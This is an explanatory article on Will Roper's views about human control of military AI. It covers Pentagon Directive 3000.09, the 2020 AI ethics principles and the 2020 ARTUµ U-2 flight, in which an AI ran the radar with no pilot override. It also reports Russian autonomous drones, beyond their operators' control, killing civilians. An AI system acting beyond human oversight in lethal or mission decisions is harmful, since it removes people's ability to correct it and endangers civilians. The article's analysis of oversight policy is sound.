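# Will Roper on human control and human-machine teaming in military AI

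## Who Will Roper is, and the Pentagon rules in force when he held office

Will Roper is a former Pentagon official who ran research and weapons buying for the US Air Force from 2018 to January 2021 and now heads a company that sells engineering software to the military. He wants the armed forces to adopt artificial intelligence quickly, with people in charge of lethal force and pilots deciding how much of their work to hand to a machine. Two sets of Pentagon rules applied to such plans while he held office: Directive 3000.09, the 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, and the five AI ethics principles adopted in February 2020.

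### Career and business interests

Roper trained in physics and mathematics and worked on missile defense before becoming the first director of the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office in August 2012. The office looked for surprising military uses for systems that the government or private industry already had. According to his official U.S. Air Force biography, *Dr. Will Roper*, the office's annual budget grew from $50 million to a request of $1.5 billion for 2018. In one project, fighter jets released 103 micro-drones, then the world's largest drone swarm.

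Project Maven, which applied commercial image recognition to military intelligence, began in the same office. Roper told the story in an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, published as *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). By the end of 2015 he had read enough from Google and Microsoft to believe that their algorithms could do military work. The Pentagon had tried automatic target recognition in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s and failed each time, so he faced "crossed arms around the table" when he asked its investment committee for $50 million. Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work approved the money. Most people date Maven to April 2017, when Work signed a memo creating a much larger version. The interviewer, Gregory Allen, put its peak spending at about $500 million a year. Roper said the program then "hit the wall" because the military lacked the data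 infrastructure that AI needs. This account of Maven's origin is Roper's own, and most of the office's work remains classified.

His other relevant program there was Avatar, which he began describing in 2016. Avatar was to supply attritable aircraft, meaning uncrewed aircraft cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. They would fly ahead of a piloted fighter, some with sensors and some with weapons, while the pilot directed them. Roper thought that an aircraft carrying the sensors, the weapons and the decision maker together had become too slow and too exposed. An enemy watching radar would also have to guess whether a given blip was a scout, a weapons carrier or an F-35. Avatar is an early case of human-machine teaming, in which a person and an AI system divide one mission's tasks and work at the same time. Some senior Air Force officers disliked it, partly because it required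 new tactics and training and partly, according to Roper, because it diminished the pilot's mystique.

In February 2018 Roper became the Air Force's acquisition chief, overseeing more than 550 programs and over $60 billion a year. In that job he reused Avatar's original name, Skyborg, for a program to build autonomy software that different low-cost uncrewed aircraft could share. In December 2020, a month before he left, an AI program called ARTUµ ran the radar and tactical navigation of a U-2 spy plane.

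Roper then went to Volansi, a maker of cargo drones. He joined its board in March 2021 (FlightGlobal), and the company announced him as chief executive on 8 July (Censer 2021, *Drone company names Roper CEO*). The Air Force had given Volansi a Skyborg contract in December 2020, while Roper was still running acquisition, but the timing does not show that he was involved in the award. He and the company promised to draw on his ideas and not on his access (Defense Daily, *Volansi and Roper Pledge to Use Roper's Ideas on Commercial/Military Integration*). He soon left. The Department of Defense's 2022 biography, *The Honorable Dr. Will Roper*, describes "a brief tour" at a drone startup that had already ended.

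His present company, Istari Digital, bears more directly on his arguments. Breaking Defense's *Istari unveils Lockheed partnership in hopes of digitally certifying aircraft* (2024) describes its main Air Force contract, a $19 million award from September 2023. Istari and Lockheed Martin are trying to use digital models to get a modified X-56A drone approved for flight before anyone builds it. In June 2024, Istari received a $9 million contract to link the Air Force's separate digital engineering systems. Istari Digital (2025) announced another $9 million for the certification work, and Istari Digital (2026) announced an $8.6 million contract to connect engineering data across defense suppliers. The four awards total about $46 million.

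So Roper stands to gain if the Pentagon accepts one of his own arguments. He told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon needs a different certification process for drone wingmen, "something that looks more like software development", and Istari sells tools for that kind of process. He seems to have held this view before he had the company. At CSIS he traced it to his Air Force years, when he saw Formula One teams building race cars "like software" and tried, with difficulty, to do the same for aircraft. His financial interest matters most when he talks about the speed of certification. Airworthiness concerns whether an aircraft is safe to fly. The directive's testing rules apply to the separate question of whether its software will pick the right target.

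### Human in, on and out of the loop

People who debate military AI usually sort weapons by what a human has to do before or during an attack. Suppose an armed drone is searching a valley and its software identifies a missile launcher.

With a human in the loop, the drone reports the launcher and holds its fire until a person approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the drone begins the attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person still launches the drone and chooses the valley, but the drone attacks without anyone approving or supervising that particular strike, perhaps because the enemy has jammed its radio link.

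The first two arrangements differ in practice when the operator does nothing, whether from distraction or uncertainty. The attack is prevented if the operator is in the loop but goes ahead if the operator is on the loop. For this reason, *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a person is nominally on the loop but supervises so little that the weapon is effectively out of it.

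### Directive 3000.09 as it stood in 2012

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) contains none of these three phrases. Its categories depend on who selects the target. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the directive on 21 November 2012. A revision in May 2017 changed only office titles and references, so the same rules applied throughout Roper's time as acquisition chief. The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, after he had left.

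Under the 2012 definition, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". This includes human-supervised weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further input to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only "individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected.

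The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop, supervised autonomous weapons to a human on the loop, and other autonomous weapons to a human out of the loop. The first match is only approximate, because a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones and time its own shot, provided that a person decides which targets to engage. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves after launch, are also semi-autonomous. A weapon therefore meets the definition if an operator has selected a specific group of launchers as its targets, even if nobody approves each shot.

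The central rule requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". A US government white paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The Service interprets human judgment as covering decisions about how, when, where and why to employ a weapon, without requiring manual control of it. Human Rights Watch had already asked how broadly the standard could be interpreted and whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would meet it, which the 2012 text does not settle.

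Developers must verify the hardware and software and then test the weapon under realistic conditions, to ensure it works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete an attack within the time its commander and operator intended, or else break off or seek further human input. It must be robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to unintended attacks or let an unauthorized party take control. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface, see its status and follow clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

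Even after the weapon passes its initial operational evaluation, developers must run regression tests on any later change. These tests check whether new software has broken something that used to work, with attention to critical safety features. If the change creates a new operating state, developers must also test the weapon's behavior in that state. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order a new operational test of the whole system. Frequent software updates of the kind Roper favors would trigger these requirements each time, although the directive calls for automated regression tools "whenever feasible".

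Some weapons also needed approval from three senior officials: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics (a department-wide post, separate from Roper's in the Air Force), and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to approve the weapon before formal development and again before the military fielded it. Three groups were exempt:

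- Semi-autonomous weapons, lethal ones included. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed aircraft that loses its communications, it must not go on to select and attack new targets by itself.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, so long as they do not select people as targets. Human Rights Watch gives the Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, as an example of comparable technology.
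- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic jamming.

The drone in the valley needs no senior review if an operator selects the launcher. If the drone selects the launcher itself and fires a missile at it, the review is required even with a person supervising, because hunting launchers is not local defense. If the drone only jams the launcher's electronics, it is exempt with or without a supervisor. In cases of "urgent military operational need," the three officials could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive all of the review's requirements except the legal review.

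The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service also states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In 2013, Human Rights Watch read the directive as in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, with possible waivers, and as recognizing a basic requirement for a person in the loop when lethal force is at stake. The group had a point that approval is hard to get. But what it called a waiver of the ban on lethal force is the ordinary approval procedure, which any military service could use to propose such a weapon, and the rule on human judgment does not require a person to approve each attack.

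It is hard to judge how the review worked in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. By then the directive was more than six years old and Roper had been at the Air Force for about a year. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed approval, or officials had placed every candidate in an exempt group. When the question came up again at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons.

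### The AI ethics principles of February 2020

Much of Roper's work lay outside the directive or at its edge. The directive covers weapon systems but excludes unarmed uncrewed aircraft, and its 2012 text does not mention artificial intelligence. Software that sorts images for analysts, as Maven's did, is not a weapon under the directive's definitions. The AI ethics principles are broader, applying to both combat and non-combat uses.

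They came from the Defense Innovation Board, a group that advises the Pentagon on technology, which recommended them in October 2019 after 15 months of consultation. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. The board's chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who later became a backer of Roper's company, according to Istari Digital. Roper has since joined the board himself. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives the five as follows, here shortened except for the key phrases:

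- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology and how it operates, with methods, data sources and documentation open to audit.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
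- Governable: the department "will design and engineer AI capabilities to fulfill their intended functions", with "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" as well as "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

"Governable" comes closest to a rule about human control, but it concerns stopping a system that has started to go wrong. A drone that attacked the launcher without human approval could still comply if it had a working shutdown mechanism. The wording also doesn't specify whether a person or other software must shut the system down. The directive is more specific about weapons, requiring procedures for trained operators to deactivate functions. Neither document requires those operators to approve an attack beforehand.

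## Who decides to use lethal force

Roper has described the human role in stricter terms than either document. In 2019 he said that people always keep the decision to use lethal force, though he allowed an exception if the United States had no other way to compete. By 2024 he was predicting combat too fast for a person to follow.

### His statements from 2017 to 2024

In March 2017, while still at the Strategic Capabilities Office, Roper complained at an event of the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, that every story about autonomy in the Pentagon came with a picture of the Terminator. Breaking Defense reported him saying that this kind of autonomy was in "a future I just can't see". Air & Space Forces Magazine (2017) covered what appears to be the same talk, which it dated to 28 March. It reported his reason, which was that uncrewed systems find it very hard to make strategic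 choices about things outside their data, so "I'm going to need people connected to the machine".

In 2019, when he was the Air Force's acquisition chief, Roper told Nicholas Thompson of *Wired* that lethal decisions are "always retained by people", unless the country had no other way to compete. He did not expect the policy to change soon.

On 18 December 2020, three days after the ARTUµ flight, Roper met reporters from the Defense Writers Group (2020). Zack Biggs of the Center for Public Integrity asked whether competition with China and Russia might push the United States into using AI too early, especially in lethal systems, and how that pressure would affect ethical limits. Roper said the country should keep accepting those limits and that they should motivate it to stay ahead. "We're going to have to work harder than they do," he said, because rivals would hand machines decisions that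 Americans would not. The transcript has an inaudible gap after the word "ethics", so he may have said more about which decisions he meant.

His 2024 interview at CSIS is harder to reconcile with "always". Recounting the thinking behind Avatar, he said that the OODA loop (Air Force shorthand for observe, orient, decide and act) would in time tighten into a knot "so small there can't be a human inside of it". The OODA loop describes the tempo of a fight, so it is different from the loop in "human in the loop", though a fast enough tempo would force the person out of both. Later he repeated the prediction for future warfare in general, saying the cycle would be "tighter than humans". One person would no longer look at a radar screen, judge the threat and decide to pull the trigger. The decisions would be spread across many machines, and "whether we have accountability over those lethal decisions"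 would come under scrutiny.

In the same hour he said that AI would be "very dupable" and that a human in the loop would be worth having "at least for the next chapter of history". He was explaining why the Air Force will still need pilots, so the remark is weaker evidence of his views on who fires the weapons. He does not seem to have discussed the subject publicly in 2025 or 2026.

### His two reasons

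Roper has given an ethical reason and a practical reason for keeping people in charge, usually without separating them. They need separating because better technology could remove the practical reason and leave the ethical one untouched. The ethical argument, pieced together from 2019 and 2020, goes like this:

1. The United States should not hand certain decisions to machines, even if its rivals do.
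2. Some rivals will, and may gain an advantage from it.
3. The United States can make up for that advantage by being better at AI in other ways.
4. It should therefore keep its limits and develop AI faster.

Roper treats his opening premise as a settled fact about American values and never explains it. That is reasonable for a procurement official, but it leaves him with little to say to someone who doesn't share the premise. His argument depends mostly on the claim that the United States can make up the difference. If that claim is false, his 2019 exception applies and machines may decide to use lethal force.

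The practical argument dates from 2017:

1. AI copes badly with situations outside its data, and an enemy will try to deceive it.
2. People cope better with the unfamiliar.
3. A machine connected to a person therefore performs better than a machine alone.

This would justify human control only while AI stays fragile, and Roper himself put a time limit on it with his "next chapter of history". It also doesn't cover everything he wanted to do in the meantime. In December 2020 he said that AI was ready to fly Skyborg's attritable aircraft without a pilot. He acknowledged that an enemy might trick the software, but said "that's not as big of a deal" with an aircraft the Air Force could afford to lose. He is right about the financial loss, but the price of the airframe hardly matters if the aircraft is armed and the enemy tricks it into attacking the wrong people. Only the ethical argument rules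 out taking that risk.

One case complicates the claim that people cope better with the unfamiliar. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, when he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorized them to shoot, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants people to keep making the decision, because software matches patterns and cannot judge what a figure in a window intends. He thinks AI that flagged contradictions in the reports might have helped him.

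Ramos's case is about ground combat, however. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less clutter and there are fewer civilians. Those settings make up much of what Roper was buying aircraft for. The argument from human judgment is therefore strong for a drone attacking a vehicle in a town but much weaker for one attacking a fighter jet. In the second case, Roper would have to rely on ethics or on the risk of deception.

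Ramos also told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. It isn't obvious who could say that in the dispersed network Roper described at CSIS.

### Speed and competition

The standard objection to a rule like Roper's is that a military will abandon it in a fast war. If one side's weapons attack as soon as they find a target and the other side's wait for permission, the side that waits will lose engagements until it stops waiting. Biggs asked about a version of this objection, and Roper answered that he feared misjudging how fast the country had to work to keep its ethical standards and still win, not "us losing our ethical standards". He said that AI was already speeding up the development of AI and that, because "you can't beat exponential curves", a military that joined late might never catch up.

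This is a good answer for some kinds of fighting. Software can speed up finding and identifying a target, passing on its position and choosing a weapon, while leaving the decision to fire to a person. Roper told the same reporters about a September 2020 test of the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's network for linking sensors to weapons. He described "kill chains being completed in seconds, not minutes", with AI producing the options and people still involved. A commander who gets a target that quickly can spend half a minute deciding and still act before an enemy who uses radios and paper.

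This doesn't work when the half minute a person needs to decide is too long. Better AI does not make a person think faster, and if both sides have cut the other steps to almost nothing, the human decision is the only delay left to remove. Roper predicted this situation when he described a loop with no room for a human. He had also told Biggs that the military was far behind where it should be, so by his own account the United States had not yet done the work that was supposed to protect its standards.

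One way to reconcile the rule with the prediction is for the person to decide earlier. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, prioritize targets and detonate by themselves, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). People had already made the lethal decision, so enemy jamming could not delay it. Roper has not explicitly proposed this, but it would fit his idea of a pilot directing aircraft far ahead. Deciding early is easier with parked bombers than with moving targets.

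The war in Ukraine also suggests that reaction time is only one reason to automate. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, reports that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides and that one small attack drone typically takes three to six people to operate. Most also depend on a link that the enemy can jam. Crew size and jamming give an army reasons to automate even if its operators are quick enough. Bondar and Mande expect people to move back to remote-control stations and eventually onto the loop.

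The Russian V2U drone can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. The CSIS paper states in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, describes a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 in which the drones were beyond their operators' control. Developers had trained the drones to target fuel canisters, which the Russians had identified near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

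None of this meets Roper's exception. Russia's willingness to let drones choose targets does not show that the United States has no other way to compete, and Spiderweb is some evidence that another way exists. But Roper did not specify what would count as proof or who would judge it. Officials can most easily invoke such an exception when a war is going badly, which is also when they have the least time to check whether it applies.

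People who want a legal minimum of human control would take the choice away from those officials. Moffett cites a warning from the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" on the autonomous targeting of humans. The UN aimed to conclude a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons by 2026. As of July that year, Just Security judged that the core goals were still unmet, partly because governments could not agree on definitions.

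Roper accepts that rivals will remove the human and plans to outpace them, while a treaty would try to stop them. If it worked, his exception would be needed much less often. But the states most likely to remove the human are the least likely to sign or comply. Bondar and Mande describe Russia as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that apply in the West. They want the United States to experiment with autonomy now, in its own exercises, since "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Roper would probably agree. A legal minimum need not prevent such experiments, because an exercise can test how well software picks targets without letting it attack anyone.

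### "Always" compared with the directive

Roper did not cite Directive 3000.09 in any of these remarks, so the following comparison is an interpretation. Suppose a fighter pilot is directing an armed drone flying some distance ahead.

**The pilot approves each target.** This satisfies Roper's rule. The directive treats the drone as semi-autonomous even if the pilot selects only a group of targets, and Just Security gives an example of how broadly that might apply. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible if they do so and break the laws of war. Roper's question about accountability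 therefore also arises with semi-autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon treats as the less worrying category.

**The pilot supervises and can veto.** The directive allows this, usually after senior review, but Roper's phrase "retained by people" is harder to apply. The pilot kept the decision in the sense that they could have stopped the attack. But if the pilot is busy evading a missile, the drone attacks anyway, and the ordinary meaning of the phrase seems to exclude this case. Which reading Roper intended matters because in a fight "tighter than humans" the attack could be over before the pilot knew there was anything to veto.

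Roper's rule forbids a drone from picking targets alone, while the directive allows it if the weapon passes its tests and reviews. His "always" is therefore stricter than the policy of the department he worked for, but his exception is looser because he attached no approvals or tests to it. This comparison may read too much into a remark in a magazine interview, and he presumably expected the normal procedures to apply.

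The Pentagon's practice may be closer to Roper's rule than to the limit of what the directive allows. Just Security found no reports that the US military had authorized any offensive, fully autonomous weapon as of July 2026, though the Pentagon had not directly said that it had authorized none. Technology is not the main obstacle, since Israel's Harpy drone was finding and destroying enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s. Anduril's Altius drones can execute a whole mission, and the company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each attack. The operator is in the loop because Anduril and the military have arranged it that way. They could probably move the operator onto the loop without building a new aircraft, so this kind of human control is easy to keep or to drop.

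### The directive since 2023

Roper's forecast that the policy would not soon change was right for several years. The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023, four years after the *Wired* interview, and kept both the standard of human judgment and the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The new text tied AI in weapons to the ethics principles of 2020. It also added an exemption from senior review for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment. That exemption could cover an attritable aircraft protecting itself, but not one that seeks out people to attack.

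The larger challenge to the forecast came on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of the Biden administration's restrictions. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, calls it a sweeping revision of those guardrails. The debacle in the title was a February dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, which previously had no fixed schedule for revision, and requires a review every year after that.

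The order to update the directive doesn't indicate how the policy will change. NSPM-11 calls on agencies to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" and also requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems. The outside proposals would mostly make the directive clearer or broader. A proposal in Just Security would have the Pentagon state how narrowly an operator must define a target group and explain where AI agents that plan operations fit in.

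Bondar and Mande would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to the software that commands drones, whenever that software meets the same test. This would matter for the force Roper wanted, in which many cheap aircraft share the same software and a network assigns their targets. Reviewers who examine one aircraft at a time could miss where the targets are chosen.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. Roper's forecast has therefore held for the central rule at least until the summer of 2026, but it is not yet known whether it will hold after the update.

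Meanwhile, the Pentagon is reorganizing for more autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress does not pass the legislation the command needs, the secretary can delegate existing authorities, according to the memo. Written limits may also be weaker in practice than they appear. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October report by a congressional watchdog on the department's AI weapons and projects, including target recognition. Officials admitted that these weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines.

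## The AI as co-pilot: what ARTUµ controlled and what the pilot kept

On 15 December 2020, the Air Force let an AI make a decision about the use of a spy plane's radar, and the pilot on board could not overrule it. No weapon was involved. Three days later, Roper told reporters that Americans would keep some decisions from machines. The flight is the most detailed public example of what he meant by an AI co-pilot, although in one respect it was the opposite of what he recommended.

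### The flight

The aircraft was a U-2, a single-pilot reconnaissance plane that flies at about 70,000 feet, from Beale Air Force Base in California. The Air Force identified the pilot only by the call sign Vudu. The U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot* says the pilot and ARTUµ flew a reconnaissance mission during a simulated missile strike. ARTUµ's main job was to find enemy missile launchers, while the pilot looked out for threatening aircraft, and both used the same radar. ARTUµ played against another computer program, which Roper described to the Defense Writers Group as a "fairly smart system trying to thwart it". The mission lasted two and a half hours, according to Breaking Defense.

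Roper started the project by challenging the U-2 Federal Laboratory, a five-person Air Force team at Beale. He first asked how quickly the team could update the plane's software in mid-flight, and the answer was two days and 22 hours. In mid-November he asked for an AI co-pilot, and it flew a month later, according to Defense News' *The tiny tech lab that put AI on a spyplane* (2021). Beale Air Force Base's *Old dog teaches DOD new tricks* (2020) puts the challenge two months before the flight. The contractor Booz Allen Hamilton gave a figure of under 40 days. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the company modified an open-source learning algorithm, built two games in which the program practiced sharing and controlling a sensor, and made a web-based display for the pilot.

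### How ARTUµ learned

The algorithm was µZero, also written MuZero, which Google-owned DeepMind designed to play games without knowing their rules in advance. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how the program turns its input, such as a Go board, into an internal summary. For a possible move, it predicts the points it would score immediately, the best move to make next and how well the game will go from there. It chains these predictions to look several moves ahead, and in board games it ran 800 of these simulations before each move. It then compares its predictions with the actual results, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and adjusts itself to improve later predictions.

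The Air Force replaced the board game with a simulated reconnaissance mission. Finding a target earned a reward, while missing one or getting shot down brought a penalty. Roper described the process in a follow-up article the next month, which ELE Times reposted as *The Air Force Flew an AI Copilot on a U-2*. ARTUµ began with no common sense about war. At one stage it predicted that enemy air defenses would shoot down the enemy's own aircraft, and it had to learn otherwise by trial and error. The Air Force counted more than half a million simulated training runs before the flight. Roper later wrote of a million simulated missions, and it is unclear why the figures differ.

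Hunting launchers differs from Go because an enemy hides its launchers, while both Go players can see the whole board. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Booz Allen and the laboratory may have solved this problem in their modified version, but their public accounts don't explain how. Kahn (2020) reports in *Air Force A.I. test raises concerns over killer robots* that DeepMind had no role in the project and learned of it from the press.

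### One radar, two jobs

Suppose ARTUµ is halfway through scanning a valley where a launcher may be hidden, and the pilot wants the radar to check for an approaching fighter. The radar cannot fully do both at once. A program trained on rewards and penalties might choose between them based on how each outcome was scored in training. In this invented example, finding a launcher earns 1 point and losing the aircraft deducts 10.

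If another half minute of scanning has a 60 percent chance of finding the launcher, the expected gain is 0.6 points. If leaving the sky unwatched for that long adds a 2 percent risk of losing the aircraft, the expected loss is 0.2 points, so the AI keeps scanning for the launcher. If signs of a fighter raise the added risk to 10 percent, the expected loss rises to 1 point and the AI switches the radar to self-protection. A program like µZero would use a learned estimate of its future score instead of calculating each risk separately, but the trade-off would be similar.

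If the designers had set the penalty for losing the aircraft at 5 points, a 10 percent risk of loss would have subtracted only 0.5 points, and the AI would have kept looking for the launcher with a fighter nearby. The designers would have decided before takeoff how much danger to the pilot a launcher was worth. A pilot who disagreed could not take back the radar, but could turn the plane around because ARTUµ did not control the stick.

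The pilot's search for fighters may have reflected the demonstration's script more than how U-2 pilots normally protect themselves. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane's Sensors* (2020) noted that the U-2 does not usually carry a radar designed to search for aircraft. Its usual radar looks sideways to make images of the ground, although a recent version might also be able to search the air. Aviation Week's *AI Co-pilot Demo On U-2 Points To Future Applications* identified that imaging radar as the one the pilot and ARTUµ shared.

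Aviation Week also reported that ARTUµ could not use the plane's other sensors. U-2 crews often use passive receivers, which pick up enemy signals, to direct the radar. Without them, the AI may have performed worse. The developers accepted this limit because they valued the pilot's trust more than performance.

### "Co-pilot" and "mission commander"

In an opinion article for *Popular Mechanics*, Roper called ARTUµ a "computerized copilot". In the same article, as quoted in The Hill's *Air Force uses AI on military flight for first time*, he called it "the mission commander, the final decision authority on the human-machine team". Roper thought ARTUµ had outdone its namesake R2-D2, the *Star Wars* robot that assists the pilot Luke Skywalker, because R2-D2 never had such authority. A co-pilot normally answers to the pilot in command, so the two descriptions conflict unless they refer to different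 kinds of command.

| Command of | What it involves | Who had it on the flight |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor | Choosing what the radar searches for, and when | ARTUµ, with no pilot override |
| A mission | Setting priorities, accepting risks and deciding whether to continue | Shared between ARTUµ and the pilot |
| An aircraft | Flying it | The pilot |
| A weapon | Selecting a target and attacking it | Nobody, since the U-2 was unarmed |

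Control of the mission is the only difficult case. A reconnaissance flight exists to collect information, so whoever controls the main sensor decides much of what the flight achieves. ARTUµ also directed what the Air Force called tactical navigation. Roper told the Defense Writers Group that it had complete control of navigation and "zero control of anything else". Presumably it worked out where the plane should go and the pilot steered, although neither Roper nor the Air Force spelled this out. The pilot could still have abandoned the mission, however, so ARTUµ did not have final authority, even as mission commander. Vudu told *The Washington Post*, as quoted in The War Zone, that the AI's role was "very narrow" and that "for the most part I was still very much the pilot in command". Defense One's *The Air Force Used AI to Operate the Radar on a U-2* called ARTUµ "a robotic radar operator",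 which is the most accurate of these descriptions, although it leaves out navigation.

Roper used the grander title deliberately. In a longer extract of the article, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Just Controlled a Military Plane For the First Time Ever*, he argues that occasionally putting AI in charge could improve the odds in combat. Yet when he described future cockpits to reporters two days after the article appeared, he went back to the Luke Skywalker and R2-D2 arrangement. Pilots would develop an instinct for when their AI was performing well, handing it more work when it was and "pull[ing] the reins back" when it wasn't. Designers had to give them a knob for doing so. Vudu had no such knob for the radar. People could decide before the flight which job to give the AI, but the pilot could not take that job back if the AI made a choice the pilot disliked.

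### The missing override

Aaron Gregg covered the flight for *The Washington Post*, and Intelligent Aerospace excerpted his story in *In a first, Air Force uses AI on military jet* (2020). In the Post's story, Air Force spokesman Josh Benedetti said the designers had left out the override "to provoke thought and learning in the test environment", a remark Kahn quotes.

This is a defensible reason for a test. No real enemy was hunting the U-2, so a bad choice by the AI would have done little harm, and the Air Force could see how a pilot worked with a machine that did not take corrections. But an override would also have been informative, because the team could have recorded each time Vudu used it and checked whether the pilot or the AI was right. Roper also wrote that ARTUµ's command was less about the particular mission than about how fully the military must embrace AI, which suggests that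 the missing override was partly a demonstration for the rest of the Pentagon.

It is also unclear whether Vudu could have switched ARTUµ off altogether, which is closer to what the "governable" principle requires than overruling one of its choices. Human-machine teaming does not by itself give the person a veto. As far as anyone has reported, Vudu was out of the loop on the radar choices, despite sitting in the aircraft and working with the AI throughout.

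Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield and a spokesperson for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, called Benedetti's explanation disingenuous. He told Kahn that the reconnaissance had helped select targets for a missile strike in the exercise, and that software directing lethal action was only a small step from there. He added that fighting at "machine speed" makes human oversight meaningless.

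### Finding a launcher and attacking it

Sharkey is right that the radar search was part of a process that could end in an attack, but under the Pentagon's definitions, searching is further from attacking than he suggests. Its 2012 directive defined target selection as determining that a target "is to be engaged", which goes further than finding the target. ARTUµ passed the locations of launchers to the pilot, according to Defense News. It did not determine that anyone should attack them, and it had no weapons to attack them with.

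The directive's weapons rules also did not apply to the flight, because a plane with a radar and no weapons is not a weapon system. The 2012 exclusion for unarmed uncrewed aircraft did not cover the U-2, which had a pilot. The Department of Defense made this explicit when it reissued the directive in 2023 and excluded unarmed platforms with people on board as well.

The flight therefore could not test Roper's rule that people keep lethal decisions. Testing it would require an AI that proposes targets, a person who approves or rejects each simulated attack, and some deliberately false targets to see whether the person catches them. The test would also have to address the stronger part of Sharkey's worry, which is that an AI that controls the search influences the lethal decision even with a human in the loop, because a commander can approve an attack only on a launcher that has been found.

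ARTUµ's next assignment would have come closer to falling under the 2012 directive. Roper wrote in January 2021 that the laboratory was adding electronic warfare, including jamming. The directive treats electronic attack as a form of fires, the military term for using weapons against a target. An AI that chose which enemy radars to jam could therefore have been an autonomous weapon system, though it would probably have been exempt from senior review because it would use non-lethal force against equipment.

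### What one scripted flight can show

The flight showed that a small team could adapt a commercial game-playing algorithm, install it on an aircraft whose design dates from 1955 and let it run a radar while a pilot flew. Roper said the pilot found it helpful and it worked faster than people can. The Air Force said the pair achieved the mission's objectives. But the Air Force did not say how many launchers were found or missed, and did not describe a comparison flight by a pilot alone, so there is no way to tell how much ARTUµ helped.

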